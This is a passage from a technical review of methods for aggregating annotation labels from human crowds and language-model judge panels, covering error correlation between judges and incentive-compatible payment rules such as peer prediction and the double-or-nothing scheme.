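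For 42 of the 45 words, the fitted model gave at least 80 per cent of the labels a probability above 0.99, although the students had agreed poorly on many of those words. But the study had no answer key, and with 25 labels per sentence the independence assumption makes near-certainty almost automatic. The students' labels matched the crowd's most common answer more often than they matched the model's. Passonneau and Carpenter still prefer the model's labels, partly because they found no sign that a student's label carried more information than a crowd worker's. That finding is a good argument for buying many cheap labels instead of one expensive one, but it doesn't show that the model is more accurate than a vote.

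Some of the disagreement arose because the dictionary listed separate senses that mean nearly the same thing, and reweighting annotators can't resolve that. For the verb "meet", in 19 per cent of cases the student chose "fill or meet a want or need" and the crowd's favourite was "satisfy a condition or restriction". The dictionary's next version dropped the sense the crowd favoured.

When checked against an answer key, the model is sometimes clearly more accurate than the alternatives, as it was on Zhang and colleagues' 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. But broader comparisons found many ties. According to Ahn, Paun and colleagues showed in 2018 that annotation models perform about equally well when annotators are comparably reliable. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, a 2017 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, showed that stable estimates of reliability need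 many labels per item. But on datasets with about five or more labels per item, many advanced methods did no better than majority vote in a comparison by Li and colleagues, which Burrell (2023) cites in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Evaluating Information Elicitation Mechanisms and Information Aggregation Algorithms*.

Majority vote can easily match the best weighted vote. Suppose five annotators answer a two-class question, four of them are right 80 per cent of the time, and the fifth guesses at random. Majority vote and the best possible weighted vote are then both right 89.6 per cent of the time. If two of the five guess, majority vote drops to 82.4 per cent, while a weighted vote that ignores the guessers stays at 89.6 per cent.

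Burrell's study tested whether Dawid–Skene or item-response models better fit the errors of real crowds. In item-response models, as in GLAD, the chance of a correct label depends on the worker's ability and the item's difficulty. Burrell also fitted versions with separate abilities and difficulties for each true class. The study used seven two-class datasets with known answers, covering subjects such as the sentiment of tweets, the relevance of web pages and the species of birds in photographs.

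Dawid–Skene fitted best on three datasets, and an item-response model with separate parameters for each class fitted best on the other four, though the two measures of fit disagreed on one of those four. So in about half of these crowds, items in the same class differed enough in difficulty to be worth modelling.

The one-coin assumption, that each worker is equally accurate on both classes, fared worse. Burrell measured the gap between each worker's accuracy on the two classes, then repeated the measurement 999 times with the true labels shuffled. In all seven datasets, the real gap was larger than chance could plausibly explain. The median gap ranged from 6.5 percentage points for sentences from film reviews to 41 points for the bird photographs.

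Only the bird photographs had a distinct group of experts. In the other datasets, the best workers were not much better than typical ones, so there was less to gain from weighting votes. Even for the bird photographs, the experts mattered less than one might expect. On 27 of the 108 photographs, most experts were right and most non-experts were wrong, but the majority of all workers was still right on 17 of those 27.

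### AGORA and small sets of items

Unlike a crowd, a panel of language models has few annotators, and each can label every item. Items with human ratings are usually scarce, and the buyer needs them to check the panel. Ahn developed AGORA for sets of a few hundred items or fewer.

AGORA assumes that each item has a hidden quality θᵢ on a continuous scale, with a standard normal distribution. Each judge has a sensitivity αⱼ, which is always positive, and a series of rising thresholds βⱼₖ:

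P(judge j rates item i at k or higher) = 1/(1 + exp(−(αⱼθᵢ − βⱼₖ)))

The thresholds describe how severe the judge is. Suppose the ratings are 0, 1 and 2, and a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and thresholds of −1 and 1. This judge rates an item of average quality (θ = 0) as 0 in 27 per cent of cases. A more severe judge, with the same sensitivity but thresholds of 1 and 3, rates the same item as 0 in 73 per cent of cases, so a rating of 1 from the severe judge is better evidence of quality than a 1 from the first judge.

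A judge with a sensitivity near zero gives the same spread of ratings to good and bad items, like a spammer in a crowd. AGORA's prior pulls the sensitivities of uninformative judges towards zero and has little effect on the others. EM alternates between estimating the items' qualities and the judges' parameters, without human ratings. An item's estimated quality is roughly an average of the judges' ratings, corrected for each judge's severity, with weights that grow with the square of the judge's sensitivity.

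This takes K parameters per judge on a K-point scale, while a confusion matrix has K² cells. On a five-point scale, that is 5 parameters against 25 cells, and it takes many items to fill the cells. Ahn found that 25 per cent of the cells had fewer than five observations with 1,600 items, and 86 per cent did with 50 items.

Ahn tested the methods on news summaries (SummEval), conversational replies (Topical-Chat) and English-to-German translations (WMT22). The five judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models. The scores below are rank correlations with human ratings, so a score of 1 would mean the same order as the human ratings. Scores for 50 items are averages over 50 random subsets.

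| Items | Mean | Trimmed mean | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE | CARE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, all 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.538 | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.544 | 0.556 |
| SummEval, 50 | 0.526 | 0.545 | 0.529 | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.534 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat, all 360 | 0.672 | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat, 50 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.662 | 0.696 |
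| WMT22, all 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.418 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| WMT22, 50 | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

With all the summaries, Dawid–Skene is well ahead of the plain mean and level with AGORA. With 50 summaries, its lead over the mean almost disappears, and on WMT22 it falls slightly behind. GLAD and MACE, which have fewer parameters per judge, hold up better. On SummEval, so does the trimmed mean, which drops each item's highest and lowest ratings and estimates no parameters.

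Sparse tables are only part of the explanation. Dawid–Skene also treats the ratings as unordered classes, so it doesn't assume that a judge is more likely to confuse a 5 with a 4 than with a 1. Ahn isolated the effect of an ordered scale by giving every judge in AGORA the same sensitivity when combining the ratings. With 50 summaries, this version scored 0.540, so more than half of AGORA's lead over the mean came from using an ordered scale, and the rest from trusting some judges more than others.

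Ahn chose the five judges to be uneven, which favours methods that weight them. Across 30 random pools of five judges drawn from 14 models, AGORA's average lead with 50 items over the plain mean was 0.008 on SummEval, 0.003 on Topical-Chat and zero on WMT22. Dawid–Skene fell behind the plain mean on all three, by 0.009 to 0.019.

The choice of judges can matter more than the choice of method. Gemma 4 31B, which was not one of the five, scored 0.566 on SummEval by itself, higher than any combination in the table. Combining judges can still help when they are all good. Ahn used a sample of human ratings to pick the five best judges, and AGORA's combination of them scored 0.015 to 0.046 higher than the best one alone.

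Buyers can also get around the shortage of items, because none of these methods needs human ratings to estimate the judges' parameters. A buyer with 50 human-rated summaries can have the judges rate another thousand, fit the model to all of them, and use the human ratings only to check the result. The results for 50 items apply when there are no more similar items to rate, or when running the judges is expensive.

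For pairwise comparisons, Qian and colleagues also give each judge one sensitivity parameter, which sets how strongly a difference in quality affects that judge's preferences. Their method consistently beat averaging. They consider Dawid–Skene less suitable here because it typically assumes repeated labels on each item, while a panel may compare only a few of the possible pairs.

### Panels that share their errors

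AGORA assumes that judges err independently once we know an item's quality, but Ahn didn't measure whether they do. Kohli measured this and also ran Dawid–Skene on the panel of nine language models. Each dataset had 1,000 items, and the figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
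| SNLI (the same task, other sentences) | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation is more plausible?) | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench (which response is better?) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Dawid–Skene beat majority vote on one dataset, lost on one and roughly tied on the other two. Kohli attributes this to correlation between the judges' errors, which can cause EM to misestimate the judges' reliability, as the copied labels did in the earlier example. Too little data can't be the reason, since 1,000 items give each judge at least 160 labels for every free entry in its matrix. The best single judge beat Dawid–Skene on all four datasets, but a buyer would need known answers to identify that judge.

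Weights based on known answers didn't help much either. When Kohli weighted each judge by its measured accuracy, the panel got 72.2 per cent on MNLI. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

Kohli's estimate of about two independent votes comes from a formula that survey statisticians use for clustered samples:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. On MNLI r was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes, and adding more judges could never raise this above 1/0.391 = 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step raised r slightly, to 0.456.

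More capable judges may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, formed by giving five small open-weight models two prompts each. The average among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56. Those three were right about 92 per cent of the time on average, but their three votes together were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

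The frontier models' majority was still right on 93.3 per cent of 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open-weight models was worth 3.8 independent votes but was right on only 91.5 per cent. On 300 pairs about safety, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent right against 68.0 per cent. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of effective votes doesn't predict a majority's accuracy. It is more useful for judging how much confidence to place in agreement.

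*SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which suggests using models from several developers. But Kohli found only a small gap (0.44 against 0.39), and Hossain and colleagues found no extra correlation within families on RewardBench, so using several developers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

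Models that include dependence between judges can do better. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that their Ising models improved on the classical methods in three tasks with six judges. They also prove that for some patterns of dependence, a method that assumes independence stays inaccurate no matter how many judges are added. In their simplest case, every judge says yes half the time whatever the true answer, but the judges tend to vote together only when the answer is yes. Dawid–Skene's confusion matrices would then be uninformative, but a rule based on how strongly the judges agree would become almost perfect as more judges were added.

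Besides accuracy, a buyer wants the model to be calibrated, meaning that labels given a probability of 90 per cent are right 90 per cent of the time. According to *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), researchers have studied calibration less than these methods' prediction errors and theoretical guarantees. Errors that annotators share can ruin calibration even when most labels are right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* uses the uncertainty in Dawid–Skene's output only to rank verdicts by their risk of error, which doesn't need the probabilities to be as exact.

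### When judges agree for the wrong reason

A panel of judges may agree because an answer is good, or because it is long and neatly formatted. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that scores alone may not be enough to tell these cases apart. In their simplest model, each judge's score is a mixture of quality and one irrelevant feature. Swapping the roles of the two leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so we can't tell which is quality even with unlimited data.

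Their method, VoirDire, gets the missing information by experiment. It rewrites some answers to change their length or formatting while trying to keep the content the same, and has the same judges score both versions. If the scores move, the judges were responding to something other than content. VoirDire then works in three steps:

1. For each pair of versions, record the vector Δ of changes in the judges' scores, and average ΔΔᵀ over all pairs to get a matrix G.
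2. Reduce the part of every item's scores that lies in the directions where G is large.
3. Choose the judges' weights w to maximise (variance of the weighted scores across items)/(wᵀGw + ρ‖w‖²).

The last step favours weights that separate the items well but are not very sensitive to the rewriting. The term with ρ keeps the weights from depending too heavily on a noisy estimate of G.

Shin and Sala tested panels of 11 or 20 small open-weight judges on 12 datasets. VoirDire beat every other method tested on 11 of the datasets, and CARE did best on the remaining one. On RewardBench 2, majority vote was right 57.7 per cent of the time, CARE 60.5 per cent and VoirDire 65.8 per cent. For scores on Yelp reviews, VoirDire's average error was 0.51, against 0.69 for CARE and 1.02 for majority vote.

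The comparison didn't include Dawid–Skene. VoirDire also needs some known answers, because Shin and Sala used a labelled validation set to choose the types of rewriting and the method's settings. A rewrite that makes an answer clearer would cause the method to treat clarity as a bias.

Sometimes language-model judges haven't learned the standard they are meant to apply. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares judges' choices with human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, where the options are A, B or a tie. The majority vote of eight judges not trained on these preferences matched the human choice 47.9 per cent of the time in one condition and 50.4 per cent in the other. A single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences did significantly better in both.

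### Panels of people and models

Human annotators might make different kinds of errors from language models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the labels from the nine models. Kohli drew the human labels from the pooled answers of 100 people and treated the people as interchangeable, so the estimate can't show how much particular people's mistakes overlap.

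Pooling labels from language models seems to remove about as much individual noise as pooling labels from people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured agreement between models and people with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance agreement. A majority vote among the models raised α by 0.07 on average, and one among three human coders raised it by 0.08.

*CrowdAgent* (2025) combines labels from language models and people by sending people the items on which its aggregated labels are least certain. Over 13 steps that included labelling by models and by people, its score rose from 77.9 to 88.5. The rise includes the effect of adding human labels, so it doesn't show how much the method of combining labels contributed. If the models agree on a wrong answer, the aggregated label may look certain, so the item never goes to a person.

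### Predicting a gain

A buyer can check some of the conditions for a gain from Dawid–Skene before choosing a method. One is whether each annotator gives enough labels to estimate the K(K − 1) free entries in a confusion matrix for K classes. In Ahn's random pools on SummEval, which has a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene trailed the mean with 50 items, or 2.5 ratings per entry. It was about level at 100 items and slightly ahead at 200. With two classes, 50 labels give 25 per entry. Burrell's crowds averaged between 27 and 115 labels per worker, which is probably enough for the typical worker, though not for those who labelled only a few items.

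Low agreement between judges can mean that their skill is unequal, but it can also mean that they are all equally weak. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene or GLAD when Cohen's κ between models is below 0.4. But if independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time on two equally common classes, κ is only 0.04, and equal weights are still the best choice.

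For a more specific measure, Ahn computes each judge's average correlation with the others and divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. In 60 random pools, AGORA's lead over the plain mean tended to grow with this measure (rank correlation 0.73 on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat). Ahn also added up to eight judges that rated at random. On SummEval, the plain mean fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and Dawid–Skene from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA stayed above 0.54. The measure requires no human ratings, but it can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

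To detect shared errors, the buyer needs some known answers. Hossain and colleagues used 100 of them to choose between majority vote and three alternatives, and ended up with majority vote on all eight of their datasets about factual accuracy. The same 100 answers can show only roughly whether one judge does better than the whole panel. For a judge that is right 84 per cent of the time, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the buyer can rule out a weak judge but can't choose between two good ones.

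## Why estimated accuracy is not a safe basis for pay

A buyer who has fitted the Dawid–Skene model has an estimate of every annotator's accuracy, and could pay in proportion to it or pay a bonus for each report that matches the inferred label. Either rule would reward good work if the annotators kept working as before, but annotators who know the rule can often earn more by reporting something other than what they see.

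Paying for overall accuracy can reward useless work even when nobody is trying to cheat. Slides from a workshop talk by Ipeirotis (2011) describe a worker who rated almost every website G (suitable for everyone) instead of X. The worker was right on an estimated 99.9 per cent of the G sites and 0.8 per cent of the X sites. If nine sites in ten are G, the worker's overall accuracy is 90 per cent. On Raykar and Yu's diagonal score, left unsquared here (the diagonal sum minus 1), this worker gets 0.008 and a perfect annotator gets 1. This score only works, however, if the other workers' labels show which sites are X.

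### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose every annotator reports class 1 for every item. The fitted model then puts all the items in class 1 and gives everyone an accuracy of 100 per cent. Under these estimates the observed labels have a probability of 1, so no other estimates can fit them better. Annotators who would have been right 80 per cent of the time through honest work therefore gain 20 points of estimated accuracy without looking at the items.

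The diagonal score doesn't reliably detect them. The fit puts no items in class 2, so the estimated accuracy on class 2 comes entirely from the prior. With the prior from the rater package, that estimate is 60 per cent, and each annotator scores about 1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6. An honest annotator who is right on 80 per cent of the items in each class gets the same score.

If all the annotators look at the items but swap the two labels, the model fits their reports exactly as well as it would fit honest ones. They therefore earn the same pay, and the buyer gets the opposite of what the annotators saw.

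A smaller group can gain at the others' expense. In the earlier example of four annotators, EM estimated that the annotator who copied and the one being copied were perfectly accurate. The other two agreed with the pair on 58 per cent of items, so pay in proportion to estimated accuracy would give the pair the maximum and the two independent annotators 58 per cent of it.

*Strategic Information Revelation in Crowdsourcing Systems Without Verification* (2021) acknowledges that workers could gain by always giving the same answer when pay depends on the majority. It leaves such collusion out of its model because online workers separated in time and place would struggle to coordinate. That is a good reason not to worry much about swapped labels, but annotators can settle on an obvious default answer such as "clean" without discussing it.

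A worker may also gain by conforming even when the workers haven't colluded. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that honesty is not always the best strategy when influence or pay depends on accuracy estimated by EM. In their example, all the other workers report class 1, and the model initially assumes that everyone has the same accuracy. If there are five workers and the assumed accuracy is 70 per cent, their formula gives the fifth worker's report a 98.6 per cent chance of being right if it is class 1 and a 7.3 per cent chance if it is class 2. Conforming therefore raises the worker's estimated accuracy, whatever the worker saw. The example fixes what the others report, so it doesn't show whether a worker would gain from honesty if the others were honest too.

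### When honest reports of a rare class lose money

An annotator can earn less by reporting honestly, even if everyone else is honest. Suppose class 2 has a prevalence of 0.1, two annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time on each class, and their errors are independent. The buyer pays each of them ten cents whenever their reports match.

An annotator gets signal 2 on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 per cent of items. The annotator and a peer both get signal 2 on 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2² = 10 per cent. So after seeing signal 2, an annotator expects an honest peer to report 2 with probability 0.10/0.26, or about 0.385. Reporting 2 earns 3.8 cents on average, compared with 6.2 cents for reporting 1.

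Averaged over all items, two honest annotators each earn 6.8 cents per item. If one of them stops looking at the items and always reports 1, that annotator earns 7.4 cents and saves the effort. If both do so, each earns the full ten cents.

Seeing signal 2 raises the probability that the peer will report 2 from 26 to 38 per cent, which is still less than half. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that an annotator can still expect to be in the minority after seeing a signal, so rewarding agreement is not enough to encourage honest reports. With two classes and equally accurate annotators, reporting the rarer class honestly pays more than misreporting it only if the prevalence of that class is higher than the annotators' error rate. At 80 per cent accuracy, the rarer class must make up more than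 one item in five.

Better aggregation doesn't solve this. Suppose the buyer pays for matching the inferred label, and so many honest people label each item that the inferred label is almost always correct. After an annotator sees signal 2, the item has only a 0.08/0.26 = 31 per cent chance of being in class 2, so reporting 2 is even less likely to earn the payment than it was with a single peer.

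The buyer needs an annotator who sees a signal of 2 to report it, even though that annotator should believe that the item is probably in class 1, because several weak signals together can identify a rare item. The odds for class 2 start at 1 to 9, and each independent signal of 2 multiplies them by four, so three such signals raise the probability to 88 per cent. If all three annotators report their best guess instead, the buyer receives three reports of class 1 and misses the item.

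Pay based on estimated overall accuracy also favours an annotator who always reports class 1, and is right on 90 per cent of items, over an honest annotator, who is right on 80 per cent. The diagonal score corrects this when there are many other annotators and they report honestly, since always reporting class 1 then scores zero and honest reporting scores 0.6. This removes a single annotator's incentive to deviate, but it doesn't remove the risk that everyone reports class 1.

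### The strategy as a second matrix

These failures have a common cause. For a payment rule, we need to know how an annotator's signals depend on the true label and what the annotator does with them, but the buyer sees only the reports. Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, describe the two stages with separate matrices. Let Cʲ(k, s) be the probability that annotator j gets signal s when the true label is k, and let Fʲ(s, l) be the probability that j then reports l. The matrix that relates reports to true labels is their product:

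Tʲ(k, l) = Σₛ Cʲ(k, s) Fʲ(s, l)

For an honest annotator, F is the identity matrix, so T equals C. For an uninformed strategy, all the rows of F are equal, so all the rows of T are equal too, however skilled the annotator is.

Suppose the annotator from the rare-class example, whose C has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), always reports signal 1 honestly but reports signal 2 as class 1 half the time, to be safe. Then T has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). An honest annotator who mislabels 10 per cent of class 1 items and 60 per cent of class 2 items has the same matrix.

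The Dawid–Skene model estimates only T, so it cannot distinguish these two annotators, however many items they label. Even a complete answer key would reveal only T. As with low skill and low effort, the difference matters for pay but not for combining existing labels. A better payment rule could change the cautious annotator's F, but not the other annotator's C. A matrix estimated under one payment rule may therefore not describe labels collected under a new one.

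### Grades of truthfulness

Payment rules differ in how strongly they encourage honesty. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) defines the first four guarantees below for a pair of annotators. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) defines the last.

| Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|
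| Truthful equilibrium | If the others are honest, no strategy pays more than honesty |
| Strict truthful equilibrium | If the others are honest, every other strategy pays less than honesty |
| Informed truthful | No joint strategy pays more than honesty by all, and any that includes an uninformed strategy pays less |
| Strongly truthful | Honesty by all pays more than every other joint strategy, except that it may tie with everyone relabelling the classes in the same way |
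| Dominant | Honesty pays at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the others do, and more than any strategy except relabelling if an informative peer is honest |

(Authors use these terms slightly differently. For *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), a scheme is "truthful" only if the honest equilibrium also pays the most.)

A flat fee satisfies the weakest guarantee, because it pays the same for every report. In the earlier example with equally common classes, paying ten cents for matching labels gave a strict truthful equilibrium. It did not give informed truthfulness, because two annotators who always said "clean" earned more than two honest ones. In the example with a rare class, the same rule doesn't even give a truthful equilibrium.

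Informed truthfulness allows some misreporting if it doesn't pay better than honesty. Under one such scheme, an annotator might report "monkey" for every ape without losing money. Shnayder and colleagues accept this because annotators still earn more by looking at the items and gain nothing by lying about what they see.

Even a strongly truthful payment rule can pay annotators as much for consistently relabelled reports as for honest ones. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a buyer who knows nothing about the distribution of signals can't avoid such ties, because annotators could agree to rename the classes without the buyer being able to notice. A buyer who knows the distribution can do better. With two possible signals, if signal 2 should appear on 26 per cent of items, swapped reports would show it on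 74 per cent. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett use such knowledge in the two-signal case to make honest reporting pay strictly more than any other equilibrium.

Shnayder and colleagues think relabelling is unlikely in practice because it takes coordination and earns nothing extra. That assumes people care only about pay. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) tested a case where one of several participants training a shared model tried to damage it by reversing the direction of its own updates. A scheme that rewarded any statistical relationship between reports paid this participant in full while the model got worse. A rule that rewarded matching reports paid it less, but only because most of the others were honest.

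Kong points out that a scheme in which honesty is dominant need not be informed-truthful. Suppose we add to any such scheme a large bonus for each annotator whenever the other one reports class 1. Nobody can affect their own bonus, so honesty is still dominant. But if both always report class 1, both earn more than they would by being honest. Comparing an annotator's work with other people's reports also can't make effort worthwhile if nobody else makes any, because those reports then contain no information about the items.

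### When annotators differ in unknown ways

Dawid and Skene's model is useful because annotators make different kinds of errors, but these differences also make it harder to design payments that reward honesty. Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, prove that no single payment rule can make honest reporting a strict equilibrium for all such annotators and all the beliefs they might hold about one another.

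The result assumes that there are many similar items and that annotators' signals are independent given an item's type. It also assumes that every signal is possible for every type, and that seeing a particular signal changes what an annotator expects a peer to see. Signal distributions may differ between annotators. The buyer doesn't know these distributions, and annotators' private beliefs about them may be wrong and may differ in any way.

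In a simple case, good and bad essays are equally common, and graders A and B are both right 80 per cent of the time. A thinks the other graders are also right 80 per cent of the time. B thinks the other graders see quality in reverse and are right only 20 per cent of the time. When an essay looks good to A, A expects a peer to report "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. When an essay looks bad to B, B also expects a peer to report "good" with probability 0.68.

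A and B have the same expectations about every other report too, including reports on other essays. Under any payment rule, A therefore expects the same pay as B for reporting "good", and the same pay as B for reporting "bad". If the rule makes "good" strictly better for A, who saw a good essay, it does the same for B, who saw a bad one, so it can't give both of them a strict reason to be honest.

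B's belief is strange when there are only two grades. With more classes, the same problem can arise if an annotator just thinks that other people swap two similar labels. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment scheme avoids the problem by allowing only two classes and assuming that honest reports are positively correlated, which rules out B's belief.

Radanovic and Faltings also show that a scheme that asks only for labels can make honesty a strict equilibrium even when annotators have different private beliefs about how items are perceived, as long as they all perceive items in the same way. The buyer can then use reports on other items to work out what an annotator who saw a particular signal should expect a peer to report. This doesn't work if each annotator has a different confusion matrix.

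The most direct way around the result is to use known answers, because A's and B's beliefs about other graders no longer matter if their pay depends only on an answer key. Goel and Faltings note that this can make honest work a dominant strategy, but the buyer has to spend part of the labelling budget on items whose labels are already known. Even with an answer key, a flat bonus for each correct answer can reward misreporting. In the rare-class example, it would encourage the annotator to report 1 after seeing signal 2, because the item is still more likely to be in class 1. The diagonal score avoids this by giving each class equal weight.

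The buyer can also ask annotators what they believe. In a second scheme by Radanovic and Faltings, each annotator submits a label and a prediction of how others will label the item. The scheme pays for accurate predictions and penalises annotators who give the same label to items with very different predictions. Honesty is an equilibrium but not a strict one, because consistently swapping two labels pays just as well. In the essay example, A would submit the same prediction after seeing a good essay as B would after seeing a bad one, so the buyer would still not know whose label to reverse. Shnayder and colleagues also say that forms for reporting beliefs are awkward to design and that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

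A third approach uses many items from each annotator to learn how different people's reports are related. Agarwal and colleagues take this approach because they interpret the impossibility result as applying to schemes that collect only labels, without knowledge of the signal distributions. But Radanovic and Faltings already assume many similar items, so having more items is not enough to avoid their result. The schemes that use this approach also have a weaker guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues achieve informed truthfulness only approximately, and Kong's scheme would pay grader B the same for honest grades as for consistently reversed ones.

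## Paying annotators by questions with known answers

Most of these difficulties arise because the buyer judges each annotator by other people's reports. A buyer who already knows the answers to a few questions can mix those questions in with the rest and base each annotator's pay on their answers to them.

Such payments draw on the theory of scoring rules, which pay people according to what they reported and what turned out to be true. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting their real beliefs earns people more, on average, than any other report. For example, the buyer could ask for the probability q that an item is in class 2, and pay 1 − (1 − q)² cents if it is and 1 − q² cents if it isn't. An annotator who believes the probability is p expects to earn most by reporting q = p. In the rare-class example, where class 2 makes up 10 per cent of items and annotators are right 80 per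 cent of the time, an annotator would report 0.31 after seeing signal 2 and 0.03 after seeing signal 1. The buyer can therefore tell the two signals apart, which a flat bonus for correct labels doesn't ensure.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, point out that when the buyer knows the answers, one worker's pay doesn't depend on another's, so we can study each worker's incentives separately. This holds even if the other workers have different confusion matrices or are all lazy. Annotators who agree to call every image "clean" will get every known-answer question with an objectionable image wrong.

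A buyer who wants labels instead of probabilities can use equal numbers of known-answer questions from each class. In the rare-class example, signal 2 then means an 80 per cent chance of class 2 on the questions that affect pay, so a flat bonus is enough to make honest reporting worthwhile.

### Double or nothing

Many scoring rules are strictly proper, and the general theory doesn't determine which to use. Shah and Zhou add one requirement that leaves only one rule for their setting.

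They let workers skip questions. The buyer chooses a threshold T and wants workers to answer only when their confidence in their best answer is above T. Each known-answer question gets a score of 1/T if the worker is right, 1 if the worker skips it, and 0 if the worker is wrong. With G known-answer questions, the payment is

minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × (product of the G scores)

If T is 0.5, there are three known-answer questions, and pay ranges from 0 to 80 cents, a worker starts with 80 × 0.5³ = 10 cents. Each right answer doubles the amount, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

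Answering a known-answer question with confidence p multiplies expected pay by p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T. This is more than 1 only if p is above T, so workers should answer when their confidence is above T and skip otherwise. They don't know which questions have known answers, so they must treat every question this way. With two classes, a threshold of 0.5 would never lead anyone to skip, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least one half. Shah and Zhou used a threshold of two-thirds when they asked workers whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge.

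An additive rule also gives the right incentive. With the same maximum and threshold, it could pay 26.7 cents for each right answer, 13.3 for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. But a worker who got one question wrong and skipped the other two would still earn 26.7 cents. Shah and Zhou rule this out with a "no-free-lunch" axiom, which requires the minimum payment whenever a worker attempts at least one known-answer question and gets every attempted one wrong.

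They prove that the multiplicative rule is the only incentive-compatible rule that satisfies this axiom. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so for any question, with the results on the others held fixed,

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

If the minimum payment is zero, the axiom requires that a worker who gets one question wrong and skips the rest be paid zero. If the worker had instead answered one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side of the equation would be zero. Payments can't be negative, so the pay would be zero whether that answer was right or wrong. Repeating the argument shows that one wrong answer always reduces the pay to zero. It then follows from the equation that a right answer pays 1/T times as much as a skip, which gives the multiplicative rule.

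The rule also pays random guessers less than any other incentive-compatible rule with the same maximum and minimum. In the example, someone who guesses on two-option questions earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 under the additive rule. Someone who skips every question also gets 10 cents. Shah and Zhou show that the buyer must pay such workers something, because if skipping everything earned nothing, a worker who was unsure of every question would risk nothing by guessing.

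A drawback is that careful workers often get no bonus. A worker who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 27 per cent chance of losing the whole bonus with three known-answer questions, and a 65 per cent chance with ten. Shah and Zhou reply that workers' earnings average out over the tens or hundreds of small tasks they do each day. They also extend the rule to risk-averse workers, but the buyer then has to know how risk-averse the workers are. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) instead models how cognitive biases affect workers' decisions to skip questions, and uses this to estimate the number of spammers and weight the answers.

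Shah and Zhou tested their rule on Mechanical Turk in 2013 with nine tasks, ranging from naming dog breeds to transcribing number plates. For each task, 35 workers had to answer every question and earned a fixed amount for each known-answer question they got right. Another 35 were paid by the multiplicative rule and could skip questions, and a third group of 35 could also say how sure they were. This made 945 worker-task pairs.

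Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered. But skipping leaves the buyer with fewer labels, so for the five multiple-choice tasks Shah and Zhou compared majority votes among equal numbers of workers, from 3 to 11. The votes with skipping usually had fewer errors, in many cases at most half as many, at a similar or lower cost. The experiment introduced the skip option and the new payment rule together, so it can't show how much the payment rule contributed. Shah and Zhou doubt that workers fully understood the rule after a few minutes, and expect incentive compatibility to matter more once people have had time to look for ways to game the rule.

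The version with confidence levels is less severe. In the dog-breed task, a right answer at the higher confidence level doubled a worker's pay and a wrong one reduced it to zero. At the lower level, a right answer multiplied pay by 1.66 and a wrong one by 0.67. These multipliers encourage workers to skip a question when their confidence is below about one-third and to choose the higher level when it is above about two-thirds.

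### Approval voting

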